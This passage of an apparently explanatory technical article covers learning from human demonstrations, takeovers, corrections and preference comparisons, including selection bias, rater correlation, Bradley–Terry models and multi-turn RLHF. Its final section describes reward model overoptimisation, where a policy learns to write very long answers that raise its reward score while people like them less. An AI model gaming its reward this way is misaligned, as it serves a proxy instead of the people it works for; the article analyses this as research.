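
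Zeng and colleagues also tested a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle. With two frames of input, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it took a new observation after two actions and 75% when it took one after eight. With eight frames of input, the success rates were 90% and 60%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 90% and 75% could be due to chance. With 12 frames, the best success rate fell to 75%.

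### When history helps

Both studies appeared in August 2026, and both find that human demonstrators are non-Markovian and that robots can often do without long open-loop execution. They differ on how much compounding error matters and on what should replace open-loop execution. According to Lazzati and colleagues, old observations are useful partly because they limit compounding error, and policies given a whole history usually perform very poorly. Zeng and colleagues get their best results from long histories and frequent new observations.

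The amount of data may explain much of this conflict. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found longer execution useful with 100. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the poor results of long histories to the much larger range of possible inputs, which a small dataset covers thinly. Testing delayed policies on the Markovian table-leg expert with 100 and 1,000 demonstrations would help settle the question. If the delay mainly limits compounding error, it should help with 100 demonstrations and help less with 1,000.

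Network design also matters. Zeng and colleagues used a separate encoder for the older frames in the table-leg task and on the real robot. During training, they sometimes blanked out the features of the most recent frames so that the policy could not ignore the older ones.

Whether history helps also depends on what information it adds. In the driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, the history consisted of the car's own past positions, which reveal its recent actions but little about traffic. On HalfCheetah, the second frame supplied the missing velocities, and in the pill task a longer history may show how far the robot has got. In each of these cases history can also reveal the previous action, so only rollouts can show whether the benefit of the added information outweighs the risk that the policy learns to copy that action.

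## Corrections: when people intervene and how one correction depends on the last

A person watching a rollout can take over the controls when the policy makes a mistake, instead of labelling a recording afterwards. But they also decide which moments enter the data, so some states appear far more often than others. And when a problem takes several corrections to fix, the first may look wrong without the next.

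### Which moments people label

Suppose a policy drives a vehicle for 10,000 frames under a human supervisor. In 10% of the frames, the vehicle is in a bad state, such as drifting towards the verge. The supervisor has control in 90% of the bad frames and 1% of the good ones.

| | Person in control | Person silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad frames | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good frames | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
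| All frames | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

Of the 990 labels, 900 (91%) come from bad states. If the policy's loss is 0.5 in bad states and 0.05 in good ones, its average loss is 0.095 over all frames but 0.46 over the labelled ones. More hours of supervision by the same person would not narrow this gap.

An intervention's effect on training depends on why the person stepped in. If the decision to step in depends only on things the policy can also observe, it changes only how much weight each state gets, as when a developer keeps or drops frames based on their state.

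If people's decision to intervene depends on the action they intend, the policy learns from a biased sample of actions. Suppose the policy drives straight at an obstacle. Half the time the person wants to swerve gently, by 5 degrees, and half the time sharply, by 20 degrees, for reasons that the camera image doesn't show. If they take over in 10% of the gentle cases and 90% of the sharp ones, the recorded corrections average 18.5 degrees, while the swerves they intend across all cases average 12.5. This bias is probably common, because people have most reason to step in when they want something very different from what the robot is doing.

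### Weighting the labels back

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects an average for this selection. It gives each labelled frame in state s the weight 1/p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the person has control in that state. A frame in state s enters the sum with probability p(s) and counts 1/p(s) times, so its expected contribution is the same as if the person had labelled every frame. In the example, the 900 bad frames get a weight of 1.11 each and represent 1,000 frames, while the 90 good frames get a weight of 100 each and represent 9,000.

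The weighting also makes the variance much higher. By the formula used earlier for drives of unequal length, these 990 labels are only as informative as about 111 equally weighted ones. If each takeover in a good state lasts 30 frames, the 90 labels from good states come from only three takeovers, and the estimate is even less precise. Capping the weights at 20 would raise the effective number of labels to about 211, but bad states would then make up 36% of the weighted data instead of 10%.

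The developer also has to estimate p(s). An estimate of 0.02 for good states, when the true value is 0.01, halves their weights and raises the share of bad states in the weighted data to 18%. Weighting can't help in states where the person never steps in, because those states have no labels.

Even with perfect weights, the data represent the states visited *under supervision*, not d(learner). If the vehicle would have slid into a ditch and stayed there for 400 frames, a timely takeover keeps all 400 out of the record. Estimating how the policy performs alone therefore requires runs without takeovers, or at least a rule that counts each takeover as a failure.

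### Late reactions and silence

People also respond late. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay of a rating at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 4 to 16 frames at 20 frames per second. Suppose good and bad driving alternate like sun and shade in the earlier example. If a program attaches each rating to the current frame when the person meant the driving ten frames earlier, about 20% of the ratings will be attached to the wrong kind of driving. Correlation between frames reduces these errors, because a late rating is more likely to fit the current frame when the driving changes slowly.

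A program can move each rating back by a fixed delay, but the right delay varies. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, for a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a single step of just over a second, with a different task and different trainers.

When people correct a policy by taking over, their reaction delay leaves some of the policy's worst moments in the frames without intervention. If a person takes half a second to react, then at 20 frames per second the ten frames before each takeover show the mistake but no correction.

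Silence is still evidence that a state is good. In the table above, only 100 of the 9,010 silent frames are bad, so silence lowers the probability of a bad state from 10% to 1.1%. If the person looks away half the time, and so takes control half as often in both kinds of state, silence lowers it only to 5.8%. A person may also stay silent because stepping in takes too much effort, or because they are waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

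### Learning from takeovers and from silence

Unlike DAgger, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) trains only on what people do while they have control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the policy drive until the person takes over, then record the person's actions until the person hands control back. They add these recoveries to the initial demonstrations, retrain and repeat.

Kelly and colleagues trained policies to weave between stationary cars, starting from 10,000 labels and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds. The researchers suggest that the person's labels got worse because the controls felt sluggish once the policy made more of the decisions.

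They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. HG-DAgger's policy never collided or left the road. DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and the behaviour-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. Judging from the reported rates, the DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be due to chance.

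Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of the takeovers to set a warning threshold. Their policy is a group of networks, and they measure its uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. They set the threshold at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that started below it.

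Discarding the silent frames can change the next policy so much that it makes new mistakes in new places. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, therefore keep these frames and label them with the policy's own actions. Their method, *intervention-weighted regression*, draws equal numbers of takeover and silent frames for training. In the example of 10,000 frames, each takeover frame would count about nine times as much as a silent one, and bad states would make up 46% of the training data.

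Inverse-probability weighting would instead give more weight to the good states, to restore their true proportion. Estimating how often a policy fails requires the true mix of states, but a policy in training may learn more from extra examples of states that are difficult for it.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robot-arm tasks, putting a rod through a ring and loading a pod into a coffee machine. Every method in the table except the initial policy received roughly the same amount of new human data. The figures are success rates in per cent.

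| Training data | Rod and ring (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Takeovers and silent frames, unweighted | 74.7 | not tested |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3 | 87.5 |

At least part of the gain comes from the training method rather than from collecting better data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied intervention-weighted regression to the rod-and-ring data collected with HG-DAgger, it again reached 87.3%. All these rates are for the best checkpoint of each training run, so they are probably somewhat too high for every method. Intervention-weighted regression also trains the policy to repeat what it did in frames where nobody intervened, including its mistakes just before each takeover.

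When a person doesn't intervene, it suggests that the robot's action was acceptable, but not that it was the best one available. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning, which is based on this assumption. The method learns a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each state, under the constraint that actions must score as good enough if they drew no response and not good enough if they prompted a takeover. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control, or a few hundred samples.

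*RLIF* (2023) gives a robot a negative reward when a person takes over and zero otherwise, so the robot learns by trial and error to avoid takeovers. The person needs to recognise when the robot is doing badly but doesn't have to control it well. This reward makes the method sensitive to when people step in, so the paper also tests simulated experts who step in only with some probability when the robot's action is worse than theirs by a set margin.

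Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's decision directly. In their model, people step in when the action they would take is much better than the one they expect from the robot. Let π_h(a|s) be the probability that the person would choose action a in state s. If a is the action they intend and b the one they expect from the robot, the probability that they step in is

Φ( log π_h(a|s) − log π_h(b|s) − c ),

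where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and c measures the effort of stepping in. If the person is unsure what the robot will do, the second logarithm becomes an average over the possible actions.

Suppose a driver would brake with probability 0.9, coast with probability 0.09 and accelerate with probability 0.01, and let c be 3. If the driver intends to brake and expects the robot to accelerate, the difference between the logarithms is 4.5 and the driver intervenes with probability 93%. If the driver expects it to coast instead, the difference is 2.3 and the probability of intervening is 24%. The driver is therefore about 11 times as likely not to intervene when expecting the robot to coast as when expecting it to accelerate.

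MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) trains the policy together with a model of what the person expects from the robot. Together, they predict when the person will step in and what they will do. On a real robot arm pushing an octagonal block through a matching hole, the policy succeeded in 80% of trials after four rounds of three supervised runs each, while other methods barely improved. The simulated comparisons are less convincing because the simulated experts stepped in according to MILE's own model.

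Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the real robot. Their model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural-network classifier did. It also did better than always predicting no intervention, which would have been right about two thirds of the time because people intervened at a rate of 30 to 40%. The model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits while a mistake is still easy to undo. It also assumes that people know roughly what the robot will do.

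### Preferences before and after a takeover

The robot's behaviour before a takeover can also show what the person wanted. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They turned each correction into pairwise preferences, which state that one piece of behaviour is better than another, and fitted value functions to them.

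They assumed that the correction after the takeover was better than the robot's planned continuation, and compared the two either as wholes or at 30 matching points. For behaviour before the takeover, they assumed either that the value fell at every step until the person stepped in, or that it rose to a peak and then fell. They compared either neighbouring steps or all pairs of steps.

They then tested how well each value function identified the person's goal and predicted the time left until the takeover. The table gives results from model selection, averaged over several settings. Goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution centred on the true goal. Lower is better in both columns.

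| Preferences | Goal error | Timing error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, at 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Correction against plan, as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Falling value, neighbouring steps | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Falling value, all pairs | 0.216 | 1.14 |
| Peak and fall, neighbouring steps | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| Peak and fall, all pairs | 0.500 | 1.20 |

Comparing the correction with the plan at 30 points identified the goal best, and a fall in value between neighbouring steps predicted the takeover best. In the final comparison, combining the two gave the lowest goal error, though not significantly lower than either alone. The fall in value alone still gave the lowest timing error, though not significantly lower than the combination. The combination did about as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data.

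Comparing every pair of steps before a takeover produces many dependent comparisons from a single decision to take over. A run of n steps has n − 1 neighbouring pairs but n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, so ten seconds at ten steps per second give 99 neighbouring pairs and 4,950 in total. If the value falls at every step, the neighbouring comparisons imply all the others, so the extra pairs add no information.

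Treating all these pairs as independent evidence would produce far too much confidence from a single intervention. If each comparison favoured one goal over another by a factor of only 1.1, 99 comparisons would favour it by a factor of about 12,500, and 4,950 by about 10^205. Wang and Fitzgerald avoid this in their goal scores by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of pairs. But averaging over all pairs still gives most of the weight to those far apart in time. In the ten-second run, 81% of the pairs are more than a second apart, and the robot may have been doing nothing wrong for most of that time.

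The timing test also has its own selection problem. Every run ends in a correction, so the test measures how well a model predicts *when* someone will step in, given that they will. A robot in use would also have to recognise the runs in which nobody steps in. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet trained a robot on the learned values, so it is not yet known whether better scores on these tests lead to fewer corrections.

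### When one correction needs the next

A person who needs several corrections to fix one problem usually plans them together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. The person wants the bag on the dry side without squeezing it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push turns the bag away from the wet side but also brings the arms closer together, so on its own it suggests that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.

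Let θ describe what the person cares about, ξ_i the robot's trajectory after correction i, and r_i its trajectory just before. Earlier methods treat the corrections as independent given θ, so the likelihood of K corrections factorises:

P(ξ_1, …, ξ_K | θ) = Π_i P(ξ_i | r_i, θ).

Each factor is proportional to exp[R(ξ_i, θ) − γ‖ξ_i − r_i‖²], where R is the reward of a trajectory and γ sets the cost of changing it. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence:

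P(ξ_1, …, ξ_K | θ) = exp(D) / Z(θ), with D = Σ_i α^(K−i) R(ξ_i, θ) − γ Σ_i ‖a_i‖².

Here a_i is the force of correction i, and α reduces the weight of earlier trajectories. Z(θ) is the sum (or integral) of exp(D) over all possible sequences of K corrections. Each trajectory builds on the one before, and the model uses Z(θ) to compare the sequence with other whole sequences. In the factorised version, each correction is compared only with other single corrections.

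A small example with invented rewards shows the difference. The person can push or do nothing at each of two moments, each push carries an effort penalty of 1, and α is 1.

| What the person cares about | Reward before any push | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry side and the bag's shape | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Dry side only | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If we treat the pushes as independent, someone who cares about the bag's shape makes the first push with probability e^(−2)/(1 + e^(−2)), or 12%, because it appears to make things worse. Someone who doesn't care makes it with probability 88%. The second push has probability 95% for someone who cares and 27% for someone who doesn't, since that person gains nothing from it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.114 for someone who cares and 0.237 for someone who doesn't. Starting from even odds, we would conclude that there is only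 a 32% chance that the person cares about the shape.

The joint likelihood compares the two pushes with the three other sequences: pushing only at the first moment, pushing only at the second, and not pushing. It gives the two pushes a probability of 46% if the person cares about the shape and 26% if they don't, so the chance that they care rises to 64%. Li and colleagues approximate Z(θ) by its largest term, which would give 73% here. After the first push alone, the joint method is as wrong as the other method and puts the chance at 12%, because its data does not yet include the second push.

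With more data, treating the corrections as independent would give the wrong answer an even higher probability. After five such episodes, it would give odds of about 40 to 1 that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape, while the joint likelihood would give odds of about 17 to 1 that they do. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiment. The independent method sometimes gave the true preference a high probability early on, but ranked another preference above it after more corrections.

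In that experiment, nine people corrected two real robot arms in five episodes each. Li and colleagues told them which preference to convey, and each method had to identify it from three candidates. The joint method was right in 37 of the 45 episodes (82%), the independent method in 14 (31%), and a method that used only the final trajectory in 24 (53%). Random guessing would be right in about 15.

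The 45 episodes come from only nine people. The reported spreads were 22, 27 and 13 percentage points. If these are standard deviations between people, the 95% intervals are about 65% to 99% for the joint method and 10% to 52% for the independent method. The joint method's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The choice of candidates limits the result more. Everyone had instructions not to squeeze or stretch the bag, so a method that always assumed people care about its shape would also have scored well. A stronger test would give some participants a different preference. Having only three candidates also made it practical to calculate the best sequence of corrections for each one in advance. This calculation searches over both the times and the forces of the corrections, so a long list would require much more computation.

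The joint method helps most when fixing one problem creates another. In a simulated navigation task with 15 people, learning only from the final trajectory worked about as well as the joint method for a single robot, but much worse for a team of two. When people could correct only one robot at a time, even the best final trajectory did not show everything they wanted.

### Ratings that depend on the current policy

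Even a single rating can depend on the robot's earlier behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

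| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the same action after bad behaviour and criticised it after passable or good behaviour. The way people rate an action therefore changes if the policy improves during training. A program that averages all ratings for an action mixes praise from early rounds with criticism from later ones.

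MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the *advantage function*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the robot takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose a bad route is worth 0, a passable one 6 and the best one 10. The passable route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always takes the bad route and −4 for a dog that always takes the best one.

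The model explains the change of sign, but not all the ratings. It predicts a rating of 0 when a dog that always takes the passable route does so again, but people gave −18.3. They probably also judged the dog against a fixed standard, or lost patience when it did not improve.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses a rating f to change the policy's parameters by

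Δθ = η f ∇log π(a|s),

where η is the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If ratings equal the advantage on average, this rule follows the gradient of expected reward and reaches a local optimum.

TAMER, the older method that fits a model to the ratings themselves, can make a robot stop doing what it was just praised for. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. The robot then started moving. The single reward was smaller than the earlier rewards combined, so it lowered the estimated rating for staying still below the one for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour.

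A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform poorly even when ratings follow the advantage function. They proved that a modified, episodic version converges with this kind of feedback and two others.

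How often the robot updates its policy also affects the next correction. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people who see the robot change after each correction can tell how it interpreted that correction. If the robot learns in batches, they may not know which correction caused a given change. But batches keep the policy fixed while people rate it, which removes one source of change in their rating standards. Storing the policy version with each rating or takeover lets a developer check whether old labels still agree with new ones.

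## Comparisons that share a prompt, a trajectory or a rater

People whose rating standards shift as a policy improves can still choose the better of two runs, because they judge both at the same time and by the same standard. Language-model developers use such choices in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. But many comparisons share a prompt or a rater, so a dataset can contain far less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

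### The Bradley–Terry model

Let r(τ) be the reward of τ, which may be a whole trajectory, a segment of one or an answer to a prompt. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that a person prefers τ to τ′:

P(τ beats τ′) = e^r(τ) / [e^r(τ) + e^r(τ′)].

The probability that the better option wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 73% if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

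Developers fit a reward model by maximising the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons. Adding the logarithms is valid only if, once the rewards are known, the outcome of one comparison doesn't change the probability of another.

### Nine answers and 36 pairs

Ranking several answers to one prompt is quicker than judging every pair separately. A ranking of nine answers yields 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, but only eight independent reward differences, because the differences between one answer and the other eight determine the rest.

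The outcomes also depend on one another. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also beat C. The 36 comparisons among nine answers have about 69 billion possible combinations of outcomes, of which only 362,880 are rankings. If the answers are equally good, the summed likelihood treats each comparison as an independent coin toss, so it gives nearly all its probability to combinations that no ranking can produce.

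Suppose we use rankings of K answers to estimate how much people value length, and length has little effect. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the number of wins for each answer would have variance (K − 1)/4. In a random ranking it has variance (K² − 1)/12. Dividing the second by the first gives the design effect:

(K + 1)/3.

For nine answers this is 3.3, so the 36 pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent pairs, and an error bar computed as if all 36 were independent is 1.8 times too narrow. For four answers, the six pairs carry as much information as 3.6 independent pairs.

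The *Plackett–Luce model* gives a probability to the whole ranking. In this model, a person picks the best answer with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. If r_k is the reward of the answer in place k,

P(ranking) = Π_k e^(r_k) / [e^(r_k) + … + e^(r_K)], with k running from 1 to K − 1.

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two, each pair taken alone still follows Bradley–Terry, so a reward model fitted to the pairs converges to the right rewards as the number of prompts grows. As with correlated frames, the dependence makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

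*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) considers both pairs and full rankings. In the length example, a ranking of nine answers is worth about 12 independent pairs under the Plackett–Luce likelihood, compared with 11 when the ranking is split into pairs. Splitting therefore loses little information, and its main statistical drawback is that it makes estimates look more certain than they are. Plackett–Luce assumes that people rank from the top down. Someone who starts by discarding the worst answers would produce rankings with different probabilities.

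### Why shuffled pairs made a reward model overfit

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI models trained with RLHF. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. With 33,000 training prompts, that makes between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Treating all the pairs from a prompt as a single batch element stopped the overfitting and greatly improved the model's accuracy and log loss on validation data.

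Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them, so one pass over the shuffled pairs trains the model on the same text eight times. After a few updates, the model has probably memorised that a particular answer won. This improves its predictions on that answer's remaining pairs, because an answer that beats one alternative often beats others, but it doesn't help on new answers. If all 36 pairs are in one update, training computes every gradient before the parameters change, so memorising one pair can't help with the others in that pass. The model also processes each answer only once.

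Only the pairs that repeat the same text need to stay together. Prompts can still come in random order, and a batch can contain many of them, so this is consistent with the case for shuffling frames.

The developers also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs; otherwise, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging them as typical practice. The design effects above imply that a ranking of nine answers contains about three times as much information as a ranking of four. Equal weight per prompt therefore gives long rankings somewhat too little weight, while equal weight per pair gives them too much.

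### Labels from the same rater

Some of a rater's habits cancel out in a comparison. If someone scores everything ten points lower than other people do, both answers lose ten points and their order stays the same. But a leaning towards long or polite answers doesn't cancel, because one answer may be longer or more polite than the other. If x measures such a feature and b_j is the leaning of rater j, the log-odds that this rater prefers τ to τ′ are

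[r(τ) − r(τ′)] + b_j [x(τ) − x(τ′)].

The same b_j enters all of that rater's labels, so collecting more labels from the same rater does not average it out. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters. Two labels from the same rater then have correlation 0.1²/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.042. If 40 raters each make 1,000 comparisons, the design effect is about 43, and the 40,000 labels are equivalent to about 940 independent ones. More labels from the same 40 raters can't raise this effective number above 960, but adding 40 more raters would double it.

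New raters help this much only if their leanings are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that RLHF raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. It also notes that nobody has directly measured how strongly such raters' judgements correlate. The correlation in the example above is therefore an assumption.

The InstructGPT developers tested how well their reward models generalised to new labelers. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the held-out groups with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was not specific to individual labelers. However, this test can't detect a leaning that all the groups shared.

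Standard errors clustered by rater account for this dependence. If several raters judge answers to the same prompts, the error bars should account for shared prompts as well as shared raters. Developers can also estimate each b_j as a *rater effect*, but they can't separate the raters' average leaning from the reward. For example, if all raters prefer longer answers, the data look the same as they would if longer answers were better.

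When some people provide far more labels than others, averaging each rater's labels first and then averaging across raters gives everyone equal weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares this with a simple average over all labels on 44 cases and finds that the two differ by less than one point in every category. Weighting raters equally matters more when the most prolific raters have unusual views.

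With few labels per rater, individual rater effects are noisy. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, therefore pulls each estimate towards the average of all raters. He models a rater's score on a 0–100 scale as α_j times the reward model's score plus an offset β_j, and gives the rater's own estimate of each parameter the weight

τ² / (τ² + V_j),

where τ² is the true variance between raters and V_j is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. For example, if offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 and a single score has noise of 20, four scores give an estimated offset a weight of one half.

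Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. The method predicted held-out scores with 8.58% less error than an offset and slope shared by all raters (95% confidence interval 7.59% to 9.42%, from a bootstrap clustered by participant). Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a rater's offset cancels when two of their scores are compared and a positive slope preserves the scores' order. The method therefore helps when training uses the size of scores, but it can't correct a rater's bias towards long answers. It improves on the shared fit only once a rater has given about five scores.

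### What one judgement reveals about each step

A comparison of two complete runs has one of two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the runs are. A drive that a person calls good may also contain bad moments they overlooked or forgave.

*Outcome supervision* provides one judgement per trajectory, while *process supervision* provides one per step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that under outcome supervision, whether a step was correct can be tested only by its effect on outcomes. Suppose a wrong turn early in a drive lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%. A developer would need about 780 runs with the wrong turn and 780 without it for that difference to equal two standard errors. A person labelling each step could identify the mistake in a single run.

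Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that outcome supervision can still be enough to choose a good policy. The learner has m i.i.d. trajectories of T steps, all from one policy, and knows only the total reward of each, which lies between 0 and 1. It fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals. If one of M candidate reward functions is correct, the error in the estimated value of any policy π is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most of order

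T^(3/2) × √[C log(M/δ) / m].

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, between how often π reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the data-collecting policy does the same.

Suppose the data-collecting policy turns left or right at random at each of 20 junctions, and both roads always lead to the next junction. A policy that always turns left makes each left turn twice as often as the data-collecting policy does, so C is 2. Earlier analyses relied on coverage of whole trajectories, which would give a ratio of about a million here, because only about one in a million recorded runs turns left every time.

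The proof uses the Markov property to show why errors in the fitted rewards can't stay hidden by cancelling.

1. Fitting the totals makes the sum of the errors small on most recorded runs.
2. Take a state that many recorded runs pass through. Given that state, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it, so the variances of the two partial sums of errors add up. If either partial sum varied a lot, the total would too.
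3. The error accumulated before that state is therefore nearly the same however the run got there. If π joins the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another, it still accumulates little error.
4. States where this argument fails are rare in the data, and π can reach them at most C times as often.

The rewards of individual steps can still be wrong. Adding 1 to every reward at the first junction and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second leaves all the totals unchanged. The best policy also stays the same, but these step rewards can't replace step labels for someone who wants to know where a run went wrong.

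The number of trajectories in the bound grows like T³, where T is the number of steps, so this factor is 8,000 for 20 steps. Jia and colleagues leave open whether such factors are necessary. With Bradley–Terry comparisons instead of total rewards, their error bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. They attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When one trajectory is much better than the other, people almost always choose it, so the size of the difference is hard to estimate from their choices.

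The result is much less informative for language models that choose one token at a time, because their state is the entire text so far and reaching the last state means having made every earlier choice. If the state in the junction example included all the previous turns, C would be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state includes the full history, their coverage condition essentially becomes the one for whole trajectories. They also leave open how to extend the method to data collected while the policy changes.

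If a learner can restart from any state and complete the run many times, it can estimate how much each step matters. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the reward for each step gives the same best policy as the true reward. Using the Q-function does not always do so. In their counterexample, maximising it leads to a policy whose total reward is at least a third below the best possible.

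### Conversations that another model began

Developers often convert logged conversations into single-turn examples by treating everything before the last answer as a fixed prompt. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model began. When the model is used, the history contains its own answers instead, which is another case of learner-caused distribution shift.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address this with a method called REFUEL. Each round works as follows.

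1. Pick a turn at random, and let the current model, π_old, converse with the user up to that turn. Call the history s.
2. Let the model write two different answers, y and y′, to the same history.
3. Continue both conversations to the end with the same model.
4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model. Let D be the first score minus the second.
5. Train a new model π so that the expression below is as close as possible to D, measured by squared error:

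(1/η) × { log[π(y|s)/π_old(y|s)] − log[π(y′|s)/π_old(y′|s)] }.

An exact fit multiplies the odds of writing y rather than y′ by e^(ηD), where η sets the size of the change. On average, D equals the difference between the Q-values of the two answers. Since both answers follow the same history, this is also the difference between their advantages.

The shared history makes D more precise. If the two total scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to a fifth of what it would be for two unrelated conversations.

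Gao and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters in conversations of up to five turns, with a larger language model playing the user. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's conversations to the original model's. All four methods use the same kind of update and compare two answers by the current model. The last row shows REFUEL after two rounds.

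| Turns trained on | Source of the history | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Logged conversations | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last only | Current model | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any | Logged conversations | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any | Current model | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Training on the model's own histories raised the average by about 2.5 points, whether the method trained on the last turn or on any turn. It lowered the win rate at the first turn and raised it at the fifth. We would expect this pattern from distribution shift, since the first turn has no history that could differ from the logs.

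The win rates come from 500 test prompts, so each has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The average over five turns is less precise than 2,500 independent judgements would be, because the turns come from the same conversations. REFUEL's 0.8-point advantage over the second row at the fifth turn could easily be due to chance. People may also respond less predictably than the simulated user.

### When the reward model goes stale

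REFUEL updates the conversations but keeps the same reward model, which can become inaccurate as the policy changes. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. If the first policy's answers are 100 to 200 words long, a simple reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then learns to write 1,000-word answers, and its reward score keeps rising while people like its answers less. This failure is called *reward model overoptimisation*. More comparisons of short answers would only add evidence that longer is better.

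*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to distribution shift combined with a misspecified reward model. The reward model that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the first policy. A reward model that could represent people's preferences exactly would avoid this problem, provided the first policy's answers covered those of later policies.

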